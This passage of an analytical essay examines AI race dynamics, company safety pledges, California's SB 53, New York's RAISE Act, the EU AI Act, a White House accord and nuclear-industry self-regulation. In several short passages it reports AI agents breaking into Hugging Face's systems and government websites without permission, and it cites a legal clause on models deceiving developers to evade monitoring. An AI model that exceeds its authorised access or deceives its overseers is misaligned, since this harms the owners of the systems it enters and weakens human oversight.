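If every team knows the others' capabilities, the leader's safety level depends on the gap between it and the runner-up. With a gap of 0.2 and e = 0.5, the leader can choose a safety level of 0.4. To overtake it, the runner-up would have to cut its own safety level to 0.2, which is worth 0.2 to it. Letting the leader win is worth 0.4 × 0.5, which is also 0.2, so the runner-up gains nothing by overtaking. If the leader were any safer, the runner-up would have a reason to overtake. In general, the leader's safety level is the gap divided by e, up to a maximum of 1.

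The formulas give these probabilities of disaster when μ = 1:

| | Nobody knows any capability | Each team knows its own | Everyone knows all |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2 teams, e = 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| 5 teams, e = 1 | 80% | 83% | 83% |
| 2 teams, e = 0.5 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| 5 teams, e = 0.5 | 60% | 72% | 67% |

In this model, disaster becomes more likely as enmity increases, and usually as the number of teams increases. But adding teams can lower the risk when each team knows only its own capability, because then only weak teams cut corners, and a weak team rarely wins in a large field. At μ = 6 and e = 0.5, going from two teams to five lowers the risk from about 2% to 0.5%.

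More surprisingly, the risk is lowest when teams don't know anyone's capability, including their own. A team that knows it is slightly behind or ahead also knows that giving up some safety could decide the race. Compared with each team knowing only its own capability, knowing everyone's lowers the risk in the lower rows of the table, but raises it from 33% to 42% with two teams, e = 1 and μ = 2.

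Frontier AI companies are closest to the case where every company knows how capable the others are, because they release products and publish test scores. Outside scrutiny can add to what they know about each other. ABC News' *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (2026) mentions METR's finding that Anthropic's progress had sped up, which was useful to the public but also showed rivals how quickly they would have to move. The model gives no reason against sharing information about safety, such as whether a company follows its own rules, and Askell and colleagues expected this openness to build trust.

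These results assume that there is one race with one winner, that safety only slows a team down, and that the teams can't make agreements and have no regulator to fear. The results depend most on the assumption about safety. If customers or researchers preferred the safer team, precautions could improve its chances of winning, and the competitive pressure to cut them would partly reverse.

### The race to the top

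Anthropic's founders have long claimed that something like this reversal happens. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, describes a "race to the top", in which a careful company at the frontier shows that good practices are possible and market forces then push its rivals to adopt them. His main example is recruitment. When candidates accept a job because of some responsible practice, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down. "Almost without fail", he writes, those companies then become much more interested in the practice. He says customers and the media sometimes have a similar effect.

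Amodei stands to benefit if people believe this account, and he names neither the practices nor the companies. But the mechanism is plausible, because few people can do this research and losing several of them to a rival hurts a company.

Customers probably do less to promote safety. They will pay for a model that follows instructions and doesn't delete their files, and some work on reliability also makes a model safer. But they have no such reason to pay extra for a model that refuses to help a stranger build a biological weapon, because the refusal protects everybody equally.

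The best-known apparent case of imitation is the spread of safety frameworks after Anthropic published the first one. But METR had proposed the idea to the whole industry, and the companies that signed the Seoul pledge had promised governments that they would write a framework, though not all of them did. It is therefore hard to say how many companies would have written one only because Anthropic had.

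In September 2026, Amodei committed Anthropic to giving outside evaluators access much like an employee's, with offices, badges and company laptops. Within days Sam Altman called this a "great idea" and said OpenAI would do the same, according to ABC News' *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* (2026). Anthropic has since started working with such evaluators.

The most burdensome practice, a promise to pause regardless of what rivals do, did not spread. The three leading companies eventually made part of their restraint depend on other firms instead. Companies evidently copy each other's exceptions as well as their safeguards. Judging by this record, a practice spreads when it burdens a company much less than losing a few recruits would, and a promise to pause burdens it far more.

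The strategy works best for the leading company, but Amodei admits that being ahead also accelerates the field. In Armstrong and colleagues' model, a new team at the frontier usually raises the risk of disaster and narrows the leader's margin. Amodei believes that Anthropic's influence on its rivals outweighs these effects, making the risk lower than if Anthropic didn't exist. This claim rests on judgement, because nobody can observe a world without Anthropic.

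### Promises that depend on rivals

A conditional commitment is a promise to slow down if others do. It could solve the prisoner's dilemma, because if both companies are bound by one, neither can race alone. The only outcomes left are both slowing, worth 3 to each company, and both racing, worth 2 to each.

In 2018, OpenAI made an unusual promise to "stop competing with and start assisting" any safety-conscious project that shared its values and came close to building human-level AI first. Askell and colleagues cited the promise as a way to avoid a race to the bottom. It would have given a rival less to lose by revealing to OpenAI that it was ahead. But OpenAI would decide whether a rival qualified, and the competition between AI companies in 2026 shows no sign that OpenAI thinks any rival does.

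A conditional promise to slow down also becomes less likely to take effect as it depends on more companies. If five companies must all slow down, and each has an independent 80% chance of doing so, the chance that all five do is about 33% (0.8^5). A company can sincerely promise to slow down if every serious competitor does, including those in China, and still never have to do so.

If every company promises to slow down only after the others have, none will go first. A company can avoid this by taking a limited step and going further only if its rivals respond, so that it risks only what it gives up in that first step. Anthropic's conduct in November resembles this approach, although Amodei did not make the delay conditional on anything his rivals did.

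### Nine hours in September

In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (12 September 2026), Amodei argued that companies had to improve their models more slowly. One reason was that AI was increasingly helping to build the next generation of AI, which had made progress drastically faster since the summer. The other was that the break-in at Hugging Face had shown what a group of misaligned AI agents might do. He feared that within six to twelve months a more capable group could take over the entire internet.

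In 2023, Amodei thought a pause made little sense because models were too weak for researchers to learn much about the dangers from them. He later thought that even one or two extra years could greatly reduce the risk. His plan had three steps: placing outside evaluators inside every frontier company, coordinating among companies in democracies, and then attempting to coordinate with authoritarian governments. The first was the only step Anthropic promised to take on its own.

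Berkowitz recorded the replies to the essay. Elon Musk wrote "Dario is right" an hour after it appeared, although he had stayed out of earlier calls for a slowdown. Altman agreed at 12.30pm. At 7pm, nine hours after the essay appeared, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind wrote that the details needed work but the direction was correct.

Companies lose almost nothing by making these statements. In both games above, even a company that intends to race wants its rivals to slow down, so it has good reason to praise a slowdown in public. None of the four said how slow development would need to be. Berkowitz also suggested a political motive, since the midterm elections were 51 days away and supporting restraint might be the only way to avoid stricter rules written by somebody else.

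David Sacks, a former Trump administration official, challenged OpenAI and Anthropic to slow down without waiting for the government. If they didn't, he wrote, their proposal was either an election stunt or "just another bid for regulatory capture", an attempt to shape the rules in their own interest. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) agreed that competition made AI more dangerous, but objected that the man proposing to set the pace ran the company that was winning.

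### What the companies did next

OpenAI acted first, pausing training of its most advanced models in late September after its agents had entered government websites without permission. *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns* (Beaumont, 2026) reports that the company also held back GPT-6.1 Astra on 28 September. OpenAI's head of safety systems said that the model "didn't quite meet the bar". It had become more persistent in completing tasks, and the company had to weigh this against unauthorised behaviour.

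It isn't clear how much the September essay influenced OpenAI's new pause. OpenAI had already paused some training in the summer, and the new pause followed a new incident. *OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible* (Siddiqui, 2026) reports that Altman had also raised the idea of a voluntary pause coordinated with rivals at a staff meeting before the essay came out. Siddiqui adds that OpenAI was short of computing power and had stopped accepting new subscribers to its $200 ChatGPT plan. A company short of computing power gives up less by postponing another product that needs a lot of it.

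Anthropic announced its own delay on 30 November. It had moved the start of pretraining, the first and longest stage of building a model, from November to January. *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January* (Rojas, 2026) reported that Amodei said the company would use the time to protect its models better against theft and to improve their alignment, meaning how well their behaviour matches what people intend. He said the delay would be longer if the company wasn't satisfied with its progress by January.

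Anthropic will also try waiting 14 days after training a model that advances the frontier before using it in research meant to make later models more capable (Lotz, 2026, *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails*). This is a small restriction. If Anthropic trained such a model every three months, the wait would lengthen each cycle by at most about 15%, and researchers could keep using the previous model in the meantime.

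OpenAI answered with an essay within hours. Altman and his co-founder Greg Brockman proposed "evolving limits" on how far AI may surpass people, and proof of adequate safeguards before each major step in capability. According to Constantin (2026) in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*, they wanted AI companies to agree on these limits. OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* also praised competition for driving progress and preventing a concentration of power.

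OpenAI had suggested measuring progress by perplexity, a score for how well a model predicts text. In *People must remain in control of the future*, his commentary on the essay, the education researcher Stephen Downes (2026) called the proposal a fancy way of saying that there are no limits. That seems too harsh, because a limit based on a measurable score would be easier to check than most of what companies have promised, though OpenAI would still have to say what score it would set as the limit.

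Lotz's report mentions no matching delay by OpenAI, Google, SpaceXAI or Meta. This is weak evidence that Anthropic's example failed to influence them, because less than a week has passed and a company can change its training plans without telling anyone.

### The argument about China

Some critics, including Sacks and Leavy (2026) in *Anthropic's AI slowdown plan is a gift to China*, thought that American companies should not slow down at all. Amodei partly agrees. He wrote in September that democracies could slow down only by as much as their lead over China, since otherwise Chinese projects would overtake them. In November he put that lead at six to twelve months at most. A six-week delay across the whole American industry would use up 12% to 23% of it.

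Bauschard (2026), in *The Race to What?*, agreed that the United States could not simply stop while China continued, but thought the danger of a Chinese lead was "more asserted than demonstrated". He asked how a small advantage in AI models would become military dominance, when manufacturing, energy and alliances matter too. He also asked why anyone should assume that the United States would still control AI if it became powerful enough to outweigh these factors.

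How much of their lead American companies would lose by slowing down depends partly on how much Chinese companies learn from them. A follower that copies the leader's research will slow down somewhat when the leader does, so the lead may shrink by less than the length of the delay. It also depends on what China would agree to. According to ABC News, Amodei thought the most achievable agreement was a ban on obviously dangerous uses, such as making biological weapons. He thought joint testing of models before release would be harder to agree on, and a limit on how fast AI may improve itself harder still. He compared such a limit to Cold War treaties that capped the number of missiles but left each side with a deterrent.

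The argument that slowing down would shrink America's lead over China is much stronger against a joint slowdown than against a delay by one company. If Anthropic waits six weeks while OpenAI and Google continue, the American lead barely changes. Commercial rivalry is a stronger argument against a company slowing alone, because it would lose customers it would mostly keep if its competitors slowed too. Someone who uses both arguments can object to any slowdown, and ought to say which objection would remain if the other were solved.

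### The antitrust problem

American antitrust law generally forbids competitors from agreeing to restrict what they offer customers, but each company may still slow down on its own. The law therefore hinders the binding agreement that a prisoner's dilemma requires as a remedy.

Nine days after Amodei's essay, Scripps News' *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* (2026) reported a suit claiming that the four companies had coordinated to slow AI development, at the possible expense of paying subscribers. The plaintiffs would need to show that the companies had an agreement, and public praise for an essay is not obviously one. Even a weak case gives company lawyers a reason to discourage executives from discussing training schedules with rivals.

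Amodei wrote that some useful forms of coordination were "legally challenging" and would need government support. Altman later said that OpenAI didn't need to wait for an antitrust exemption before addressing safety. Both can be right, because the legal risk depends on the kind of coordination. Kanchwala's *'We Are Unapologetically On Team Humanity'* lists Altman's proposals as safety evaluations, independent auditors and shared standards, which a company can mostly adopt by itself. A joint limit on how fast companies improve their models is much closer to what antitrust law forbids.

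### What a delay by one company shows

Anthropic's delay in November shows that a company can slow down alone despite competition. OpenAI's pauses are further evidence of this, although incidents prompted them, whereas Amodei says that no incident prompted Anthropic's delay.

The delay is much weaker evidence against the claim that rivalry keeps slowdowns short. Amodei called six weeks "substantial" because American companies are rarely more than a few months apart, so a company with a small lead can delay for six weeks and stay ahead, but perhaps not for six months. In Armstrong and colleagues' model, the leader also has more room for safety the further ahead it is, so a race would produce roughly this kind of caution from the company that Karpf described as winning. Anthropic had also just raised more money in its public offering than any company before it, and its shares rose on the day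 of the announcement.

Outsiders can't easily measure the sacrifice either, because they don't know how firm the November date was or whether the next model will reach customers six weeks later than it otherwise would have. Moving technical staff to safety and security is better evidence of a real sacrifice, because it takes them away from the models that compete with OpenAI's.

In February Anthropic wrote that it could not commit unilaterally to industry-wide safety measures, but in November it chose to delay on its own. These positions are consistent because a company that delays at its own discretion can stop whenever the delay becomes too expensive. For the same reason, the November decision gives rivals little assurance about Anthropic's next one. Rivals would learn more if Anthropic, still dissatisfied with its safeguards, extended the delay in January even though a competitor had moved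 ahead.

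## How laws and governments change what companies promise

A law could give Anthropic's rivals more assurance than a voluntary delay does, because no company can amend a law alone. Rules can change what companies promise in four ways. Penalties make it more expensive to break a promise. A rule that covers a whole industry imposes similar costs on every competitor. The threat of a law can lead companies to regulate themselves. A company may also make fewer promises once somebody can enforce them.

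### What the laws require

California's Senate Bill 53 took effect on 1 January 2026. Its main duties apply to any company that trains a model with more than 10^26 computing operations and had more than $500 million in revenue the year before. The law requires the company's safety framework to describe how it approaches ten subjects, including capability thresholds, outside assessments, protection against theft and the risks of using models inside the company (AGORA, *California SB 53 September 2025*, 2025). But the law doesn't set the capability thresholds or specify when a company must hold back a model, so a company with lax thresholds can still comply.

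The company must also:

- publish a summary of its risk assessments when it releases a new model
- send the state's Office of Emergency Services a summary of the risks from internal use, normally every three months
- report a critical safety incident within 15 days, or within 24 hours if somebody is in imminent danger
- publish its reasons within 30 days if it makes a material change to its framework
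- avoid materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, unless it made them reasonably and in good faith.

SB 53 defines a critical safety incident narrowly. Most kinds of incident count only if someone is killed or injured, or if the harm comes from a catastrophic risk, which involves more than 50 deaths or serious injuries or more than $1 billion in damage. The exception is when a model deceives its developer to get around monitoring. This can count even if nobody is hurt, but only if it happens outside a test designed to provoke it and materially increases catastrophic risk. OpenAI's models are not known to have hurt anyone when they broke into Hugging Face's systems, so SB 53 may not have required OpenAI to report the break-in unless the models also deceived the company in this way.

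New York's RAISE Act copies most of California's law. The governor signed it in December 2025 and a heavily amended version in March 2026, according to a law firm's summary, *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026). It takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* (2026).

The amended text, the New York State Senate's *S. 8828*, is stricter than California's law in some respects. A company has 72 hours to report an incident. It must register with a new office in the Department of Financial Services, and large developers share the office's running costs. A company needs the office's agreement to report on internal use less often than every three months, whereas in California the company can specify another reasonable schedule itself. The version that legislators passed in June 2025 banned large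 developers from releasing a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm, but the amended text does not.

The European Union's AI Act puts extra duties on developers of general-purpose models that pose "systemic risk". It presumes that any model trained with more than 10^25 operations, a tenth of California's threshold, poses such a risk. Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Mistral signed the Act's Code of Practice in 2025, xAI signed only the safety and security chapter, and Meta refused to sign. Companies that don't sign must still obey the Act and show their compliance some other way.

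Signatories agree to assess four dangers in particular: loss of control, cyberattacks, harmful manipulation, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. They must give the EU's AI Office a report on each model before they release it, and must usually bring in outside evaluators. They also promise to develop, release or use a model only if its systemic risks are acceptable. Each company defines acceptable risk in its own framework, but the AI Office can see the framework and challenge it. METR (2025) has drawn up an example framework based mainly on the code's safety chapter, with blanks for the company to fill in.

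| | California | New York | European Union |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Penalties available from | January 2026 | January 2027 | August 2026 |
| Time to report a serious incident | 15 days | 72 hours | 2 to 15 days, depending on the harm |
| Enforcer | Attorney general | Attorney general | European Commission, through its AI Office |
| Largest penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation | 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |

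California's penalty clause explicitly covers a company that fails to comply with its own framework (reproduced in Counsel Stack's *Cal. Business and Professions Code § 22757.15*, 2026), and New York's does too. The European Commission can also restrict a model or order a company to withdraw it from the market.

### How much the penalties deter

A company that cared only about money would break a rule whenever the gain was larger than the expected penalty:

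expected penalty = chance of a penalty × size of the penalty

In the earlier example of a promise to pause, breaking the promise was $600 million cheaper than keeping it, even after resignations and bad press. SB 53's maximum penalty for one violation is $1 million, which Anthropic takes in about every eight minutes at its third-quarter rate of revenue. If the law applied to the company in the example, and the company thought it had a 50% chance of paying the maximum for one violation, the expected penalty would be $0.5 million. Breaking the promise would still be $599.5 million cheaper.

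Lawmakers had considered larger penalties. California's governor vetoed an earlier bill, SB 1047, in 2024, according to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53* (2025). That bill would have set penalties of up to 10% of a model's computing cost for a first violation and 30% for later ones, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53*. A California Legislature analysis shows that legislators cut SB 53's maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million before passing it. New York made similar cuts, from $10 million to $1 million and from $30 million to $3 million, according to AI Law Wiki's *New York RAISE Act Amendments* (2026).

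The next table assumes a 50% chance of the maximum penalty, a model that cost $500 million in computing, and a company with annual turnover of $68 billion, similar to Anthropic's annualized third-quarter turnover.

| Rule | Largest penalty | Expected penalty |
| --- | --- | --- |
| SB 53 | $1 million | $0.5 million |
| RAISE Act, later violation | $3 million | $1.5 million |
| SB 1047, first violation | $50 million | $25 million |
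| SB 1047, later violation | $150 million | $75 million |
| EU AI Act | $2.04 billion | $1.02 billion |

Only the European penalty exceeds $600 million. It would deter the company if the chance of paying it were above about 29%. In practice, the Commission would base the fine on the previous year's turnover, which is much lower for a company growing as fast as Anthropic, and would probably not impose the maximum for a first offence.

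This calculation understates the strength of the American laws, partly because a company can commit more than one violation. SB 53's definitions don't specify what counts as a single violation, and if a court counted each day of a breach separately, the total would rise quickly. Even so, the company in the example would need to expect 1,200 violations before the penalties outweighed the gain.

A lawsuit can also hurt a company more than the penalty does. The attorney general could obtain internal emails, and shareholders could sue if the company had told them it was following its framework. The law firm Steptoe's guide, *California Is Instituting New Compliance Obligations Under the First AI Safety Act*, mentions the loss of public goodwill and whistleblowers' right to sue a company that retaliates against them.

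The legal duty matters inside the company too. Directors of a Delaware corporation may not knowingly break the law, even when the fine would be cheaper than complying. A safety researcher who thinks a release would breach the framework can now tell the board that the release is illegal, whereas before SB 53 she could only say that the company was breaking its word. The company's lawyers will probably support her. This strengthens her position, but only if the framework is clear enough for the lawyers to recognise a breach.

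### The same cost for every competitor

A law can also change the contest between companies. In the prisoner's dilemma described earlier, each company gains one point by racing, whatever its rival does. If a law made racing cost 1.5 points in expected penalties, the payoffs would be:

| | The rival slows | The rival races |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Slow | 3 | 1 |
| Race | 2.5 | 0.5 |

A law that penalizes racing can make slowing down the better choice for each company, whether or not its rivals slow down. The companies don't need to trust each other, and because the legislature imposes the restriction, they avoid the antitrust problem that an agreement between them would raise. This works only if the expected penalty is larger than the gain from racing and the law applies to every serious competitor.

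SB 53 meets neither condition. Its penalties are small, and its definition of a frontier model excludes any model trained with less than 10^26 operations, however capable. As training becomes more efficient, a growing number of dangerous models could fall outside the law. The legislature anticipated this and told the state's Department of Technology to recommend updates to the definition every year, starting by January 2027.

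SB 53 also places a heavier burden on companies that made stronger promises, because each company has to follow the framework it wrote for itself. A company that promised to pause at a certain threshold must do so or change its framework, while a rival that promised only to consider the risks can comply easily. The European code reduces this problem by setting minimum contents for every signatory's framework.

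The reporting duties apply more evenly, though they cost some companies more than others. Anthropic described SB 53 as formalising "achievable transparency practices that responsible labs already voluntarily follow". A law like that adds little to the costs of companies that already publish their test results and more to the costs of others, which gives the first group a commercial reason to support it. But commercial advantage may not fully explain Anthropic's support. Amodei says the company argued for a stronger version than the one that passed, at a time when supporting AI regulation was politically risky for it.

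### Self-regulation under the threat of law

Companies sometimes adopt safety measures to keep a law from being passed. Maxwell, Lyon and Hackett (2000) modelled this in *Self-Regulation and Social Welfare*. In their model, citizens who want a law must spend money and effort campaigning for it. Companies can act first and do just enough that a campaign is no longer worthwhile.

Suppose a law would be worth $100 million to the public and campaigning for it would cost $30 million. If the companies do nothing, people campaign and end up $70 million better off. If the companies volunteer measures worth $71 million, the law would add only $29 million, which is less than the campaign would cost. Nobody campaigns, and the public is $1 million better off than it would have been with the law. The companies also benefit if their measures cost them less than the law would have. If campaigning cost only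 $10 million, the companies would have to offer measures worth at least $90 million to prevent a campaign.

Maxwell and colleagues tested the idea on toxic chemical releases in American states. They used membership of conservation groups to measure how easily people could organise, and found that companies cut their releases faster in states where membership was higher.

An AI company can delete a promise in an afternoon, whereas a factory that has installed pollution controls will usually keep using them after the campaign ends. If AI companies can drop their safety measures once the threat of a law has passed, the public could give up a campaign worth $70 million to it and be left with nothing.

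In *Anti-Regulatory AI*, Yew and Judge (2025) argue that AI companies use safety work to steer lawmakers towards voluntary standards, by presenting tests of dangerous abilities as a young science that the companies understand best. Their main example is Anthropic's response to SB 1047 in 2024, in which Amodei cited the immaturity of these tests as a reason not to legislate too prescriptively too early. Yew and Judge don't claim that the tests are useless or that the companies are insincere, and a practice can make models safer while also weakening the case for a law.

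Legislatures have still acted, and GovAI points out that the voluntary frameworks became a foundation for SB 53, the RAISE Act and the European rules. California's legislature cited them as an industry best practice when explaining why it wanted to make such reporting compulsory. The frameworks seem to have shaped legislation more than they prevented it, since SB 53 and the RAISE Act both require companies to have a framework but let them decide most of its contents. If Yew and Judge are right, the industry's influence is easiest to see here.

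### Promising less once somebody can enforce it

Because SB 53 requires a company to follow its own framework, every extra promise gives the attorney general another possible reason to sue. The company can avoid this by promising less, using vaguer language, or putting its more ambitious promises in a different document.

In December 2025 Anthropic became the first major AI company to say how it would comply with California's SB 53, according to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Reveals California AI Safety Law Compliance Plan* (2025). It did so in a new document, the Frontier Compliance Framework, separate from its older Responsible Scaling Policy. The older policy, which at the time contained the promise to pause, would remain voluntary.

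In October 2026, AI safety advocate Nathan Calvin criticised the new framework as weaker than the voluntary policy, writing that it had "no binding provisions whatsoever on internal deployments". In reply, Amodei defended the separate framework as necessary for flexibility, according to Mowshowitz's summary in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (2026).

| | Frontier Compliance Framework | Responsible Scaling Policy |
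| --- | --- | --- |
| Purpose | To comply with SB 53 and other legal requirements | To set out what Anthropic considers best practice |
| Main contents | Tests and safeguards for cyberattacks, weapons of mass destruction, sabotage by AI and loss of control; protection against theft; response to incidents | Thresholds, including one for automated research; regular risk reports; outside review; conduct that depends on rivals |
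| Rules on delaying or limiting internal work | None that bind, according to Calvin | Delay in a few situations that depend on competitors |
| Penalty for a breach | Up to $1 million per violation in California | None written into the policy |
| Material changes | Anthropic must publish its reasons within 30 days | Anthropic must publish the new text by the day it takes effect |

Anthropic's summary of its compliance framework is consistent with Calvin's criticism. It describes how the company assesses and reduces risks but mentions no rule limiting how Anthropic uses a model internally. SB 53 requires a framework to describe how the company manages the risks of internal use, but a company can do that without promising to stop anything. This gap matters because the most capable models now stay inside a company for weeks or months before customers can use them, and some may never be released.

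When Anthropic published the framework, it wrote that SB 53 ensured companies' transparency practices "can't be abandoned quietly" as models became more capable or competition intensified. Two months later it dropped its promise to pause, citing competition. This didn't contradict its earlier statement, because Anthropic dropped the promise openly and the promise wasn't a transparency practice. But the law had not protected the promise that was hardest to keep. Even if Anthropic had put the promise in its compliance framework, SB 53 would have let the company remove it as long as it published a justification.

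Amodei's defence is partly convincing. Anthropic often revises its voluntary policy, which includes goals the company might miss. If missing a goal could lead to a lawsuit, Anthropic's lawyers would probably remove it. Having two documents lets the company publish an ambitious policy while courts hold it to a more modest one. But readers may give Anthropic credit for the ambitious document without realising that the state can enforce only the modest one.

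SB 53 partly covers Anthropic's voluntary policy, because it forbids false statements about how a company manages catastrophic risk, whichever document they concern. If Anthropic said it was following the policy when it knew it wasn't, the attorney general could argue that the statement broke the law. The company could still change the policy, or admit that it hadn't followed it, without breaking this rule.

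If a $1 million fine is too small to stop a company from breaking a promise, it should also be too small to stop the company from making one. A company that weakens its promises because of SB 53 must therefore be worried about something else, such as litigation, embarrassment or a finding that it broke the law. That would be evidence that the law affects companies more than the size of the fine suggests, though not in the way legislators wanted.

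An early dispute about OpenAI shows how vague wording can protect a company. In February 2026 the Midas Project, a watchdog group, alleged that OpenAI had broken SB 53 by releasing a coding model, GPT-5.3-Codex. OpenAI was treating the model as High for cybersecurity, and the group argued that OpenAI's framework therefore required safeguards against misaligned behaviour. OpenAI denied any breach, saying that the wording was ambiguous and that it had meant to require those safeguards only if a model could also work by itself for long periods. Whichever reading is better, OpenAI was interpreting a rule it had written itself. A precise rule would have made the allegation easier to prove or dismiss.

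### When a government punishes restraint

Governments can also make a safety commitment more expensive to keep. In early 2026 the Pentagon demanded permission to use Anthropic's model Claude for any lawful purpose. Anthropic refused to allow its use for mass surveillance of Americans or fully autonomous weapons, and lost a contract worth up to $200 million. The Pentagon argued that the law and elected officials should decide what the armed forces may do, and that a supplier should not have a veto.

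That argument is serious, since few people would want a missile manufacturer to choose the targets. But a model's developer may know better than the buyer when the model is too unreliable for a task. Anthropic gave unreliability as one of its reasons for ruling out fully autonomous weapons, and it accepted that the Pentagon could buy from another company.

The government did more than change suppliers. On 27 February President Trump told federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products, and the Pentagon declared the company a supply-chain risk, a label meant for suppliers that an adversary might use to sabotage American systems. The label also threatened Anthropic's sales to other defence contractors. Within hours, OpenAI announced its own agreement with the Pentagon.

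Anthropic sued in two courts, and the first rulings differed. In March a federal judge in California temporarily blocked the measures, finding that the government had probably retaliated illegally against Anthropic for its public criticism. In April a federal appeals court in Washington declined to suspend a related designation while it considered the case. Neither ruling stopped the Pentagon from demanding unrestricted use in future contracts.

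For a company deciding which promises to make, keeping one can cost more than breaking another. In California, a company that breaks its safety framework risks a state penalty of up to $1 million per violation. Anthropic kept its restrictions on military use and lost a contract worth up to $200 million, and it stood to lose more. The court cases may discourage officials from using the supply-chain label again, but they won't make the government buy from a company whose restrictions it dislikes.

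### The White House accord

Seven months later, Amodei joined Trump at the White House to sign a safety agreement. The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, dated 29 September 2026, uses Trump's preferred name for AI. The other signatories were Sundar Pichai of Google, Mark Zuckerberg of Meta, Greg Brockman of OpenAI, Elon Musk of xAI, as reports still called his AI company, and Jensen Huang of the chipmaker Nvidia. According to the Free Press Journal's *US President Donald Trump, Tech Giants Sign 'Morally Binding' Frontier AI Safety* (2026), each company undertook to:

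1. monitor its models' capabilities and alignment during training and deployment, and make sure that they don't hack into systems in unintended ways
2. give an internal team the power to check that these controls work and that the company fixes any problems
3. have an independent auditor or evaluator assess the controls
4. appoint an independent committee of the board to receive reports from the internal teams and the auditors.

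Mascellino (2026) reported in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* that the accord has no penalties and creates no new regulatory requirements. Trump called it "morally binding" and said that AI companies should police themselves. None of the four undertakings sets a capability threshold, specifies when a company must hold back a model or requires it to publish the auditor's findings. The accord does include outside review, which most safety frameworks lack, but each company chooses its own auditor.

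Signing the accord required few changes from Anthropic and OpenAI. Both already had internal controls and plans for outside evaluators, and OpenAI's nonprofit had a safety committee. On paper, the accord called for bigger changes at companies with weaker procedures, such as xAI. But Musk can use his voting control to replace the directors who are supposed to act independently, as Zuckerberg can at Meta.

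The companies gained something in return. Five weeks before the midterm elections, a Reuters/Ipsos poll had found that 73% of respondents worried that AI companies had not done enough to prevent serious harm, and 55% thought it would be good to slow AI development, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, AI CEOs sign voluntary safety pact, back data centre expansion* (2026). By Maxwell and colleagues' reasoning, campaigning for a law had become easier, so the companies had more reason to volunteer something. The president had a similar interest, because he opposed new rules and needed an answer to voters who wanted them.

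The signatories disagreed about whether the accord was a substitute for law. Its text mentions possible future laws or regulations. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) reported that Amodei told reporters the accord was only "a start", while the Trump adviser David Sacks treated the matter as settled. In November Amodei proposed legislation that would require audits and embedded evaluators and limit the speed of AI development. Members of Congress also continued working on bills, so the accord has not ended the threat of a law. Anthropic's record on legislation is less consistent. Safety advocates said a draft bill it had circulated would make a dangerous model harder to stop, according to *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (Stanciuc, 2026).

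The White House also obtained voluntary commitments from AI companies in 2023, and compliance was uneven. But the new accord includes a promise to meet regularly and agree on standards, which could produce more specific rules than the four undertakings. The companies would still have to be careful about what they agreed to, because a president's signature doesn't exempt them from antitrust law.

On the day of the signing, the New York Times reported that OpenAI executives had dismissed internal safety warnings months before the company's models began hacking outside systems. OpenAI already had safety staff and a framework, so the first two undertakings would probably have changed little. An auditor who reported directly to independent directors might have made the warnings harder to ignore, but the accord would still have allowed those directors to disregard them.

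## How other industries came to adopt safety standards

The White House accord left AI companies to police themselves and choose their own auditors. Duball concluded in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* that the United States would stick to self-regulation, in which an industry writes and applies its own safety rules, with or without government backing. American nuclear utilities, chemical companies and stockbrokers have all tried self-regulation, with very different results. Carmakers resisted safety rules until Congress imposed them, and began to advertise safety once buyers could compare cars on it.

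| | What set off the change | Who wrote the standard | Who checked | What a breach cost |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Nuclear power | The Three Mile Island accident, 1979 | An industry institute, on top of the government's rules | Teams that included engineers from other utilities | Pressure from other chief executives, higher insurance premiums, trouble with the regulator |
| Chemicals | The Bhopal gas leak, 1984 | A trade association | At first, each company checked itself | Almost nothing |
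| Cars | Rising deaths and a campaign by consumer advocates, 1965–66 | The federal government | The makers, with government spot checks; later also insurers' crash tests | Recalls and fines, and lost sales after a bad rating |
| Stockbrokers | The 1929 crash and the laws that followed | An industry body, with government approval | The industry body and a government agency | Fines, suspension or expulsion from the business |

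### Nuclear power after Three Mile Island

On 28 March 1979 a valve stuck open at the Three Mile Island plant in Pennsylvania. The operators misread their instruments and cut back the emergency cooling, and about half of the reactor's core melted, although little radiation escaped. The same kind of valve had stuck open at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio eighteen months earlier, but nobody had passed the lesson on to the operators at Three Mile Island.

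A presidential commission criticised the whole industry, and by the end of the year the utilities had founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO). Every American utility with a nuclear plant joined, mainly because executives believed that another serious accident at any plant could close all of them. Joseph Rees named his study of the institute, *Hostages of Each Other* (1994), after this shared risk. The law also requires every other reactor owner to contribute if an accident does more damage than the plant's own insurance covers. The maximum contribution has recently been more than $150 million per reactor.

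INPO sends a team to each plant roughly every two years. The team includes engineers from other utilities, who spend about two weeks watching people work and then help to grade the plant from 1 to 5. INPO keeps the grades from the public, but Rees described an annual meeting at which its president showed the chief executives everyone's results. Executives with bad grades were therefore embarrassed in front of their peers, whose opinion they probably cared about most. The utilities' joint insurer also requires them to belong to INPO and considers the grades when it sets premiums.

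Peer pressure had limits. In 1987 the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, the government regulator, shut down the Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania after learning that operators had slept on duty. INPO had complained to the plant's owner for years without much effect. After the shutdown, INPO's president told the owner's board that the company's recovery plan was inadequate, and its two top executives soon left. Rees concluded that INPO could be effective partly because its members knew the regulator might step in.

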